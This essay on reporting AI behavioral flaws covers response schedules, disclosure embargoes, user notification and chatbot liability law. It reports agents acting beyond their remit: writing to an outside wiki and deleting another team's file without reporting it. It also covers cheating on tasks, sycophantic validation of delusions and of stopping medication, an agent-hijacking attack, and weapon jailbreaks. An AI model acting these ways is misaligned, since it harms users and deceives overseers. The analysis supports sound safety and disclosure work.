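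The number of trials matters as much as their length. The tester who posed as a patient planning to quit lithium saw 14 failures in 200 conversations. If the repaired model fails seven times in 200, the improvement could easily be due to chance. If the repair really halves the failure rate, the developer needs about 640 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Simulated users can produce thousands of conversations overnight, but experts also have to check the grading, which takes longer.

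### Three intervals at OpenAI

OpenAI has taken a single working day to respond in one case, days in another and months in a third. In April 2025 it decided to withdraw the HH version of GPT-4o within a weekend of releasing it. GPT-5, which was less validating, arrived about five months after the March emails to executives.

The fastest response was to a security problem. In July 2025, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. They combined these with a way of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day of being notified.

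The CAISI report was much easier to act on than the March emails, though OpenAI may also take security more seriously than behavior. The report came from experts with an established contact at the company, and it included a demonstration that a reviewer could confirm in a handful of attempts. OpenAI dealt with HH, a behavioral flaw, almost as fast because it could go back to the previous version. Nobody had a test for the problem described in the March emails, and no earlier version was known to be sound.

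The same OpenAI account describes an intermediate case. From May to August 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, submitting more than a dozen detailed reports and meeting with the company roughly once a week. The reports led OpenAI to change its product, change how it enforced its rules, and train its classifiers further. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. OpenAI doesn't say how long each fix took, but the case suggests that steady work and continued testing can reduce problems within a few months even when they don't come from a single faulty line of code.

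The five months are a better measure of how long OpenAI went without a lasting repair than of how long a repair takes, because OpenAI did not build GPT-5 in response to the emails. If the last email arrived on March 31, CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have fallen on May 15 and Project Zero's 90-day deadline on June 29. OpenAI would have missed both deadlines for a complete repair, but it could have met much earlier ones for answering the emails, looking for similar conversations and adjusting the system prompt.

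### One deadline or several

The deadline for responding to a report can be split into separate deadlines for acknowledging it, assessing it, reducing the harm, repairing the flaw and reporting back. The main argument for doing this is that a developer can promise that a person will read a report of serious harm by the next day, even though it cannot honestly promise that retraining will work by a certain day. With a single deadline, uncertainty about retraining becomes an excuse for delaying everything else. With separate deadlines, the person who reported the flaw also knows when the developer's silence is a reason to take the report elsewhere.

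Software security already has a simple timeline for this. OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a template from an open-source security foundation, gives a project 90 days before the vulnerability is made public if the project responds to the private report within 21 days.

The arguments against splitting the deadline are partly about incentives. A developer can meet the first deadline with an automated reply like the one Barton-Cooper got from xAI. It can meet the third by adding a line to the system prompt, then lose interest in the repair because the complaints will have died down. If severe flaws have shorter deadlines, the developer has a motive to grade reports as mild. Vendors also warned Project Zero that strict deadlines pull engineers away from worse flaws without deadlines, and that vendors may stop trying if they can't meet the deadlines.

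Project Zero has also abolished most special cases, including the grace period, because rules that require judgment take too much time when many reports arrive. A schedule with five steps and several grades of severity would require a lot of judgment, and there could be far more reports about model behavior.

That objection is weaker for a developer than for an outside finder. Project Zero needs a rule it can apply to dozens of vendors without arguing with them. A developer has to sort its incoming reports by severity anyway, and it has the data to do so. The incentive problems are more serious, but most of them come from the developer keeping its dates private. If it published when it received each report and when it completed each step, outsiders could see when an interim measure had become permanent. An outside panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose could hear complaints about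 grading.

No large developer appears to publish its response times for reports about model behavior, although the attorneys general asked for them in December 2025. The figures that exist, such as those for OpenAI's first bounty and Anthropic's vulnerability program, cover security reports. A developer could easily copy the format of Project Zero's tracker, which lists little more than a product and some dates. Publishing the same details for behavioral reports would not require revealing anyone's conversation.

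### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, not an existing standard. All times run from the day the report arrives. "Mild" behavior annoys people or wastes their time, "serious" behavior could lead to a costly decision or an unhealthy dependence, and "grave" behavior could contribute to death, psychosis or hospitalization.

| Step | Mild | Serious | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|
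| Acknowledge | 5 working days; an automated reply will do | 2 working days, by a person | 24 hours, by a person |
| Assess, and set a target rate | 30 days | 10 working days | 3 days |
| Reduce harm | Optional | 21 days | 7 days |
| Repair and retest | 180 days | 90 days | 60 days, or keep the restrictions in place |
| Report back to the sender | When the case closes | Monthly | Weekly until the harm falls, then monthly |

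Several of these numbers have precedents. Security vendors commonly acknowledge reports in 24 to 48 hours, US consumer-product rules normally allow 10 working days to investigate, and Project Zero gave vendors seven days when an attack was under way. OpenAI needed about 60 days for its October 2025 update to GPT-5. The other figures are guesses, and a small company might need longer for all but the grave cases.

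A mild flaw doesn't require urgent work. For example, a dozen users might complain that a model opens nearly every answer by praising the question. They get an automated reply, and within a month someone measures how often this happens and finds the praise in 60% of answers. The team sets a target of 5% and includes the change in the next scheduled update, after checking that the model hasn't become curt. The developer could also decide that most users like the praise and close the case, provided it tells the people who complained.

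A mild complaint can be a sign of a grave flaw. Complaints in mid-April 2025 that GPT-4o was a "suckup" would have been graded as mild, and OpenAI could have taken until mid-May to assess them. The schedule therefore needs a rule that each report gets the highest grade given to any similar report. If OpenAI had graded the March emails as serious, its deadline for reducing the harm would have been April 21 at the latest, three days before it began to release HH. An assessment might have missed the flaw, but a team would at least have been looking for it when the Model Behavior staff raised their doubts.

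The lithium report falls in the grave column because abruptly stopping the drug can be dangerous. Suppose the report arrives on a Monday. A member of the safety team replies on Tuesday, and by Thursday the team has rerun the tester's conversations and found a failure rate close to the reported 7%. The team then tries longer conversations where the patient argues back, and the rate doubles. It sets a target of one failure in a thousand. By the following Monday, the service is sending conversations about stopping a prescribed medicine to a more careful model, and staff are checking that people with routine questions about a missed dose still get useful answers.

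The repair is the step most likely to run late. To be 95% confident that a retrained model meets the target, the developer needs about 3,000 test conversations with no failures. If it sees three failures on day 60, the true failure rate may be above or below the target. The developer should then leave the rerouting in place, tell the tester what it measured and keep working. The tester can run conversations that the developer has never seen to check whether the repair works generally or only on the original 200 examples.

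## Whether a reported behavior should stay secret until it is fixed

Retraining a model can take months, and someone has to decide what to tell the public in the meantime. Cattell and colleagues would keep the custom of giving the developer time before publication. On the product-safety view, users should learn of a danger before the repair is ready, as parents did when Fisher-Price warned them about its sleeper a week before the recall. When bug bounties exclude model behavior, the reporter and developer often have no agreement on when to publish, because feedback forms rarely include one.

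### The argument for an embargo

The case for secrecy in software security runs as follows:

1. Publishing the details of a flaw tells attackers how to exploit it.
2. Users cannot protect themselves until there is a patch.
3. A short silence therefore reduces harm.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed works well for a coding error in a phone's operating system, because criminals could exploit the news and most phone owners could do little to protect themselves. Suppose that publication would let attackers do extra harm *a* each day and let warned people avoid harm *b* each day. Secrecy reduces harm only while *a* is greater than *b*. Harm that attackers would do anyway doesn't count toward *a*, so the case for secrecy weakens as attackers get better at finding flaws themselves.

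The conclusion also assumes that the secrecy will be brief. If the developer alone decides when to disclose a behavior, it may stay secret until an outsider reveals it. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites. They had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

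Under the disclosure framework that OpenAI published later that month, employees flag misbehavior and technical staff investigate before the company announces anything. Incidents that involve third parties or sensitive information may take longer. Pearl points out that the framework has no threshold of concern above which OpenAI must tell the public. Official reporting rules have not filled this gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

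### Spirals, manipulation and jailbreaks

Neither premise holds for a validation spiral. There is no exploit to publish, because the user only has to keep talking about a suspicion or a discovery. A warned user can also act immediately by asking a friend, starting a new conversation or trying another chatbot, as Allan Brooks did with Gemini. A relative who learns that a model tends to confirm suspicions can ask to see the conversation right away.

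If a flaw produces 1,000 bad conversations a day and a public warning would prevent 5% of them, a 60-day embargo allows 3,000 conversations that the warning would have prevented. The true share might be well below 5%, since a person who is already convinced may dismiss the warning or see it as part of the plot. But attackers would gain almost nothing from the warning, so even one that seldom works is better than silence. For instance, a warning about GG in late April 2025 would not have helped anyone misuse it.

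It is harder to decide whether to keep a report of manipulation secret when other people could copy the behavior. A tester might find that a model selling investments invents deadlines and exploits customers' loneliness, and that a particular set of instructions makes it far better at this. A swindler could use those instructions in their own product, which is a reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't apply to a description of the tactics, which could help customers recognize them. The tester can publish the description and give the instructions only to the developer.

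Whether instructions like these should be kept secret depends on how well they work. Hidden persuasion barely changed political opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so instructions for it would be of little use to anyone trying to change votes. The result may not apply to fraud, where a swindler can profit from a few victims even if most people resist.

Publishing a finding without its dangerous details already has some official support. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain why they built a test and which contexts its results apply to. The UK's AI Security Institute describes it as a case for maximum transparency that still allows "selective disclosure", such as withholding datasets about chemical or biological hazards and insights into jailbreaks. But a developer can dismiss a flaw as theoretical when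 the details are withheld, as in Schneier's account. A tester can reduce that risk by having an independent evaluator confirm publicly that the withheld instructions work.

The argument for an embargo is much stronger for a jailbreak that extracts weapon-making instructions. Anyone can copy the input, and the people at risk can't protect themselves by changing how they use a chatbot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so an embargo also gives the developer time to do that.

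Keeping a jailbreak secret helps only if the developers who need to fix it know about it. Stanford CRFM warns that researchers sometimes tell just one developer about a flaw that affects many, which leaves the others' models open to attack. Developers also need people to read the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI support public programs for reporting ways around safeguards, but warn that sorting the reports could be costly and that developers need sound security practices first. If a model is free to download, a fix won't reach the copies people already have. Keeping a jailbreak for such a model secret does little to speed up protection, although it may still keep the method from some of the people who would misuse it.

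### Reasons to wait when there is no attacker

A finder may still have good reasons to hold back a report about flattery for a short time, the most important being to check that the report is correct. In its May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they looked for effects that could invalidate a result, such as refusals that hide the behavior being tested. For instance, a model that refuses to discuss medicines at all will never praise anyone for stopping one, so a careless tester could rank it as the least sycophantic.

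The people in the transcripts need protection too. Removing a name may not hide who someone is if the conversation mentions a small town, an unusual job and a recent divorce. A mother who wants to publish her son's chats should ask him first, but he may be too ill to answer. That is a reason to delay publishing the transcript, or never to publish it, but she can still describe the model's behavior without quoting him.

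False alarms also do harm. Someone who relies on a chatbot to practice for job interviews or get through lonely evenings might abandon it because of a result that a later test overturns. The finder can reduce this risk by reporting the model's version, the number of trials and the uncertainty, and by advising people what to watch for instead of telling everyone to stop using the model.

The developer should also have a chance to reply, since it may know that the tester used an outdated version or misread a setting. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, sensibly shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information for redaction, but does not let them remove unfavorable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Some agreements give the developer more control.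 According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators of one developer's models may publish independently only after the developer conducts a review that can lead to redactions.

None of these reasons justifies waiting for a repair. Under the schedule above, the developer has three days to assess a report of grave behavior and ten working days for serious behavior. That would usually be enough time to rerun the tests and get a reply. If the developer needs longer to find out how common the behavior is, the finder can publish the result as preliminary.

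### Gray Swan's public tracker

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that names models and publishes how badly they behave. It has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, several of which test how models behave when no one is attacking them. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

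| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An attacker learns very little from these figures, but a company choosing an agent can use them the same day to pick another model or check the agent's work more closely. The tracker also covers sycophancy and dark patterns, which are tricks that steer people toward choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns.

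Neither the tracker's main page nor the coverage of its launch shows whether Gray Swan told the developers before it published. TechCrunch asked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines Lab for comment, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of the story, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But a reporter's request is no substitute for advance notice from the tester, because a developer that learns its score from a journalist has little time to find a mistake.

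Such a mistake could matter, because the test has only 25 scenarios. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly chance. The gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to explain by chance. A week's notice would not have hurt users much, and it might have brought errors in the close comparisons to light.

Equal notice also matters because Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a customer could learn of a weakness months before a rival does. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers these customers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. These measures help, and giving every developer the same few days to respond would remove another reason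 for suspicion.

Gray Swan publishes every result but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data and developers can't train their models to pass the test. The items can therefore stay private even after a flaw is fixed. However, a developer can't rerun the exact scenarios to dispute its score. An independent auditor with access to the items could settle such disputes while keeping the items private.

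The tracker also includes jailbreak results, such as each model's chance of complying with a single request for help with a chemical weapon. These rates could direct a criminal to the most vulnerable model, but a criminal can find that model by trying several. A company deciding which model to offer its customers may have no way to run thousands of attacks, so publishing the rates is reasonable even where publishing the attacks would not be.

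### Telling users who were already exposed

A public warning may not reach people who have already used the flawed model. The attorneys general wanted companies to notify exposed users directly, much as companies do after a data breach. In that case, the company checks its records to find whose data the thieves could have reached, then writes to those people so they can change a password or watch their bank accounts.

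Part of this approach applies here, because a developer can send the same message to everyone who used a version without reading any conversations. But to find the few people the version harmed, the developer would have to draw conclusions from private conversations, often about illness, religion or a marriage.

OpenAI has described a method that makes such a search more feasible. Its reasoning models look for subtle signs in users' reactions that a model has misbehaved, even when the users haven't noticed. This can help engineers find a flaw without knowing who the users are. But writing to those users turns a pattern in the data into a judgment about a particular person.

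The judgment will often be wrong. Suppose 500 million people used a flawed version and 0.1% of them, or 500,000, were harmed by a conversation. A classifier that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would produce 450,000 correct notices and about 2.5 million mistaken ones. Roughly 85% of the recipients would learn for no good reason that the company had searched their conversations and thought they might be unwell. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to the automatic review of agents, cautions that the company's checks can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag shows only that someone should look.

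Even a correct notice can expose a secret. A husband who shares an account with his wife may not want her to read that he has been asking about psychosis, and an employer may control the account an employee used to discuss a diagnosis. A message that gives only the dates, the model version and the kind of bad advice reveals nothing about the recipient.

A workable system would start with that general message. The developer could then offer a tool that users can run, if they choose, to search their own history for, say, conversations about stopping a medicine, with the results shown only to them. The developer should search histories and contact individuals without asking first only when the danger is grave and the search can be narrow, as when a model has recommended a fatal dose of a common drug. People who use the model through another company's product would have to hear from that company,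 because the developer may not know who they are.

Data-breach notification is a good guide for contacting everyone who used a flawed version of a model, but not for telling individuals that the flaw affected them. Developers also shouldn't wait for a repair before sending the general message, since it is most useful while people are still talking to the model. Whether the law requires a warning is a separate question.

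### A rule for publication

The choice between secrecy and openness should depend on whether publication would mainly help attackers or users. A finder can apply that test to each part of a report, because the text that warns users is often separate from the instructions for reproducing the behavior.

| Behavior | Publish after a short check | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Validation spiral | The behavior, the versions, the failure rate and advice for users and relatives | Private transcripts, unless the people in them consent; some test items |
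| Manipulation that others could copy | The tactics, how to recognize them, and which versions use them | The instructions that make the model better at it, until a repair or a deadline |
| Jailbreak | That it exists, which developers know, and when they learned of it | The working input, until a repair or a deadline, and for weapons of mass destruction perhaps permanently |

The approach in the bottom row resembles Project Zero's practice of announcing that it has reported a flaw before it gives details. If a developer ignores a jailbreak that could help someone build a biological weapon, the finder can publish the dates and say that the developer failed to respond. This keeps some of the pressure of a deadline without releasing the jailbreak.

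Developers would probably object to early publication of findings about flattery. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a "nuanced approach" to transparency that keeps evaluations effective. A developer could add that publishing a named developer's failure rate will frighten people who don't understand the test and hurt the companies that outsiders study most. The short check addresses some of these concerns, and publishing comparable results for several developers, as Gray Swan does, addresses more of them.

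Others would want more openness than the rule allows. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Cotra is writing about the danger of losing control of AI, but the point also applies when a finder withholds the instructions behind a manipulation result, because readers then have to trust whoever checked it. Supporters of full disclosure would add that developers act faster when the details are public.

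Special cases also take time to argue over, which is why Project Zero dropped most of them. Finders and developers will argue over whether a manipulation technique is dangerous enough to withhold. A default can settle many of these disputes. If they can't agree within the time allowed for checking, the finder publishes the warning and withholds the instructions while a coordinator decides. Finders who consider the instructions harmless will resent this default, as will developers that consider the warning misleading.

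## What knowledge of a flaw changes in civil liability

An unpublished report about a model's behavior can still matter in court. If the model later injures someone, that person's lawyers can demand the developer's records and use the report to show what the company knew and when. Courts distinguish actual knowledge, which is what a company knew, from constructive knowledge, which is what the law treats it as knowing because it should have found out. Leaving a report unread therefore gives a developer only limited protection, and how much depends on the claim.

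### Which claims depend on knowledge

Injury law in the United States is mostly state law. The table uses California's rules because many of the private suits over ChatGPT are in California courts.

| Claim | What the injured person has to prove about knowledge |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company knew or should have known of the risk |
| Negligent failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of the danger, and that users would not realize it |
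| Strict liability for failure to warn | Generally accepted science had revealed the risk, or could have, when the company supplied the product |
| Strict liability for design | Nothing |
| Punitive damages | Usually that a senior person knew of the danger and consciously disregarded it |

Under strict liability, a company pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. A design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A company can therefore lose a design case over a danger that nobody had reported. The company's knowledge still helps the injured person, because a company that discussed and rejected a safer design will struggle to argue that none existed. Many other states require proof of a reasonable alternative design, which brings the claim closer to negligence.

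Suppose a patient stops taking lithium after a model praises the idea, and ends up in the hospital. If the developer already had the tester's report of 14 failures in 200 conversations, the patient can use that report alone to prove the developer knew about the flaw. Without the report, the patient has to show that a careful developer would have run such a test itself. The design claim requires neither showing, though the patient still has to prove that the model caused the injury.

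Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the company, depend partly on who knew. In California, an officer, director or managing agent must have had the guilty knowledge or given the approval. The emails that Sam Altman forwarded to colleagues in March 2025 could therefore matter more than Allan Brooks's messages to OpenAI's support staff, even though Brooks described the harm far more clearly. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. Ford's managers had seen the tank fail in crash tests but began production without inexpensive fixes.

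### Warnings and recalls after a sale

A company often learns of a danger only after customers have the product. The usual starting point for this situation is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under its 1998 volume on products, a seller is liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned, which requires four things:

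- The seller knows or reasonably should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The Restatement's rule on recalls is much narrower. It makes a seller liable only if the seller fails to carry out a recall required by a government order under a statute, or begins a recall voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. The institute reasoned that recalls are expensive and that regulators can weigh the costs better than a jury hearing one case.

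California's standard jury instructions are less protective of manufacturers. Under instruction 1222, on warnings, jurors decide whether the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger, whether it should have realized that users would not see the danger, and whether a reasonable manufacturer would have warned them. Under instruction 1223, jurors can also find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or retrofit a product, even if no agency ordered it to. The injured person must show that the manufacturer learned of the defect after the sale and that a reasonable manufacturer would have acted. Under both instructions, the injured person must also prove that the manufacturer's failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

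### A product that the maker supplies every day

Most disputes over post-sale warnings involve makers of old machines who have lost track of the owners. The developer of a hosted model has account records and can put a message on every user's screen, so it easily meets the conditions of being able to identify users and reach them. Sending one general message is also a small burden, so it is hard to argue that it outweighs a serious risk.

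The developer has better arguments on the other conditions. It can deny that a handful of reports showed a substantial risk, and it can argue that users already knew about the flaw. By late April 2025, newspapers and social media were full of jokes about ChatGPT's flattery. But users who knew that the chatbot was annoying did not necessarily know that it might confirm a delusion.

These rules also assume that the company supplied the product before it learned of the danger. But a developer that keeps a flawed version of a hosted model running supplies it again each time someone opens a conversation, even after learning of the flaw. When OpenAI kept the GG version of GPT-4o in service after acknowledging that it was sycophantic, it acted more like a carmaker that keeps selling cars with a known fault than one that fails to recall old ones. A person injured after the acknowledgment could rely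 on the ordinary duties of a seller without needing the narrow rule on recalls.

The rules for warnings after sale would still matter in two situations. First, a user may have formed a delusion before the developer had any notice and still hold it after the repair, so only a later warning could help. Second, a developer that has released a model for anyone to download is in much the same position as the maker of old machines.

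In Michael Lines's complaint against OpenAI, Tech Justice Law also alleges negligent undertaking, a claim that does not depend on a sale. Under this doctrine, someone who undertakes to protect others must use reasonable care, at least if those people rely on the protection or if carelessness increases the danger. A developer that tells users it will route sensitive conversations to a safer model could face such a claim if the routing often fails. One drawback of the doctrine is that a developer can avoid this liability by promising no protection.

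### Knowing about a flaw and knowing about a person

A developer may know that its model tends to encourage dangerous plans without knowing that any particular user has one. That knowledge supports a duty to repair the model and warn users generally. If the developer knows that a particular user is dangerous, even though the model has behaved well, it faces the separate question of whether to close the account, contact a relative or call the police.

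American courts are cautious about requiring anyone to prevent violence by a third person. The main exception depends on a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

OpenAI faces lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. Survivors allege that the company knew of the shooter's plan and made a "conscious decision" not to tell the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province has also sued, alleging that staff flagged the messages as dangerous and recommended notifying the police, but OpenAI's leaders rejected the recommendation (Law360,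 *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by September 18 (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On December 7 it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

The alleged notice is weaker in the suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, because nobody is said to have read the accused gunman's ChatGPT messages beforehand. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on ammunition and on when and where he would find the most victims. Fortune (2026) reported that Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI and said that it "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. That allegation is about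 a flaw in the product. Joshi also makes one about Ikner himself, that his questions, taken together, "made it clear there was reason for concern", according to the complaint as quoted by CyberScoop.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the Florida federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the plan and was under no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about knowledge is strong if knowing means that an employee had read the messages, but weaker if the company should have had software that noticed them. However, a court that treated a developer as knowing everything on its servers would push it to inspect everyone's conversations, including those of people researching a novel or a news story. Even if OpenAI should have noticed the messages,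 the court could still find that it owed the victims no duty to call the police.

A third case involves a direct report from someone in danger. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. She is suing for negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. OpenAI says it suspended the man's account on April 8, 2026, when it was "first informed of the situation". The woman's lawyer says the company had refused to act "for months". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April a San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that her lawyers receive the chat logs. A dated acknowledgment of each report would settle much of a dispute like this.

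A report about one person can also be evidence of a flaw in the model. If ten relatives write about ten different users whose delusions ChatGPT confirmed, the developer has to consider those users and also investigate the model. Even if it reasonably concludes that it has no duty to contact the families of other users, it could still have a duty to test the model.

### The suits over harm to users

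Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim defective design, negligence and failure to warn, and allege that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT and that its liability is limited, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

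Adam died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the HH update, so the testers' objection to HH can't show what the company knew in time to protect him. His parents need earlier evidence, such as the March emails or the flags on his messages. Someone injured in the autumn of 2025 could use all of this evidence, plus that summer's press reports and OpenAI's admission in August that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion.

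In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of February 3, San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raine case with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order paused challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over, so it did not address whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough about notice. Allan Brooks, one of the 12 plaintiffs, messaged OpenAI's support staff after he was harmed, so his messages can't prove prior notice in his own case, but people injured later could use them to show notice. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, alleges both actual and constructive knowledge, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' review of the case, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three suits it announced in October to join the group, including two by people who say ChatGPT caused their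 psychosis.

A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his belief in conspiracies against him. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of the parallel state proceedings. Courthouse News reports that the judge refused and accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law". The ruling decided only where the case would proceed.

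*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced an important early ruling on a chatbot maker's liability. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the design and failure-to-warn claims proceed. The judge also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged Google's "actual knowledge" of the chatbot's harms, according to her lawyers at Tech Justice Law. Sufficiently alleging knowledge is much easier than proving it, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes. The case shows that such claims can survive a first challenge, but it leaves open how much notice is enough to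 win.

Knowledge has a different role in the suits that eight states filed on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main charge is that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. The states allege that whistleblowers and other insiders had given the company reason to know of the dangers. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users, and the courts have not yet ruled on the merits. State consumer-protection laws often don't require proof that a company knew its claim was false, though knowledge can increase the penalty. A developer with many unresolved reports can lower this particular risk by describing its model honestly, even if it hasn't yet repaired the model.

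### Four defenses

Strict liability applies to products, so a developer may argue that its model is not one. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Garcia court treated a chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features, though Mondaq describes the question as still open. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, describes the ruling as part of a trend in which courts look at what software does.

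If OpenAI wins this argument, its knowledge becomes more important because the remaining claims depend on it. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed product liability claims against several platforms but let negligence claims proceed, along with a claim that Meta had concealed risks. In *Social Media Cases* (March 2024), the same court rejected a claim of negligent failure to warn that did not involve a product, but let the plaintiffs rewrite it. A service provider may therefore have a weaker duty to warn than a manufacturer with the same knowledge.

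Section 230 is a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing what other people write. It fits chatbots poorly because the developer's model writes the reply. Plaintiffs also avoid it by suing over features such as memory and flattery. If Section 230 did apply, notice would make almost no difference, because courts have long held that a service keeps its immunity after someone tells it about harmful content.

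**Speech.** OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment in the Florida State University case. In October 2026 Joshi replied that the amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Garcia court accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is a useful precedent for developers. A federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check its contents, even though two people became critically ill after relying on it. But unlike a book, a model adapts its answer to each user and may praise a plan because the user seems attached to it. The precedent is also weaker for a developer that has already received evidence of a specific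 danger.

Proving that a developer knew about a flaw doesn't prove causation, because the plaintiff must also show that the flaw contributed to the injury. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals are relevant, though a few harmful answers could matter more than hundreds of good ones. In a claim about warnings, the plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have changed what happened. Notice can help with one part of causation, since a defendant's argument that a user's suicide or crime was too unexpected to be its responsibility is less convincing if there were earlier reports of the same outcome.

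### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes software a product, including AI systems that people use through the cloud, so a developer can't avoid liability by calling its model a service. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer knew of the flaw.

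Under the directive, personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user who develops psychosis could qualify, but one who was merely upset would not. A man who quits his job because a chatbot confirmed his suspicions could recover lost wages under the directive only if he had also suffered an injury it covers. The directive also excludes information as such, including the contents of an e-book. Developers will probably argue that a harmful answer is information. Claimants can reply that they are suing over the software's tendency to flatter rather than the words of a particular answer. National courts will have to decide how far the exclusion extends.

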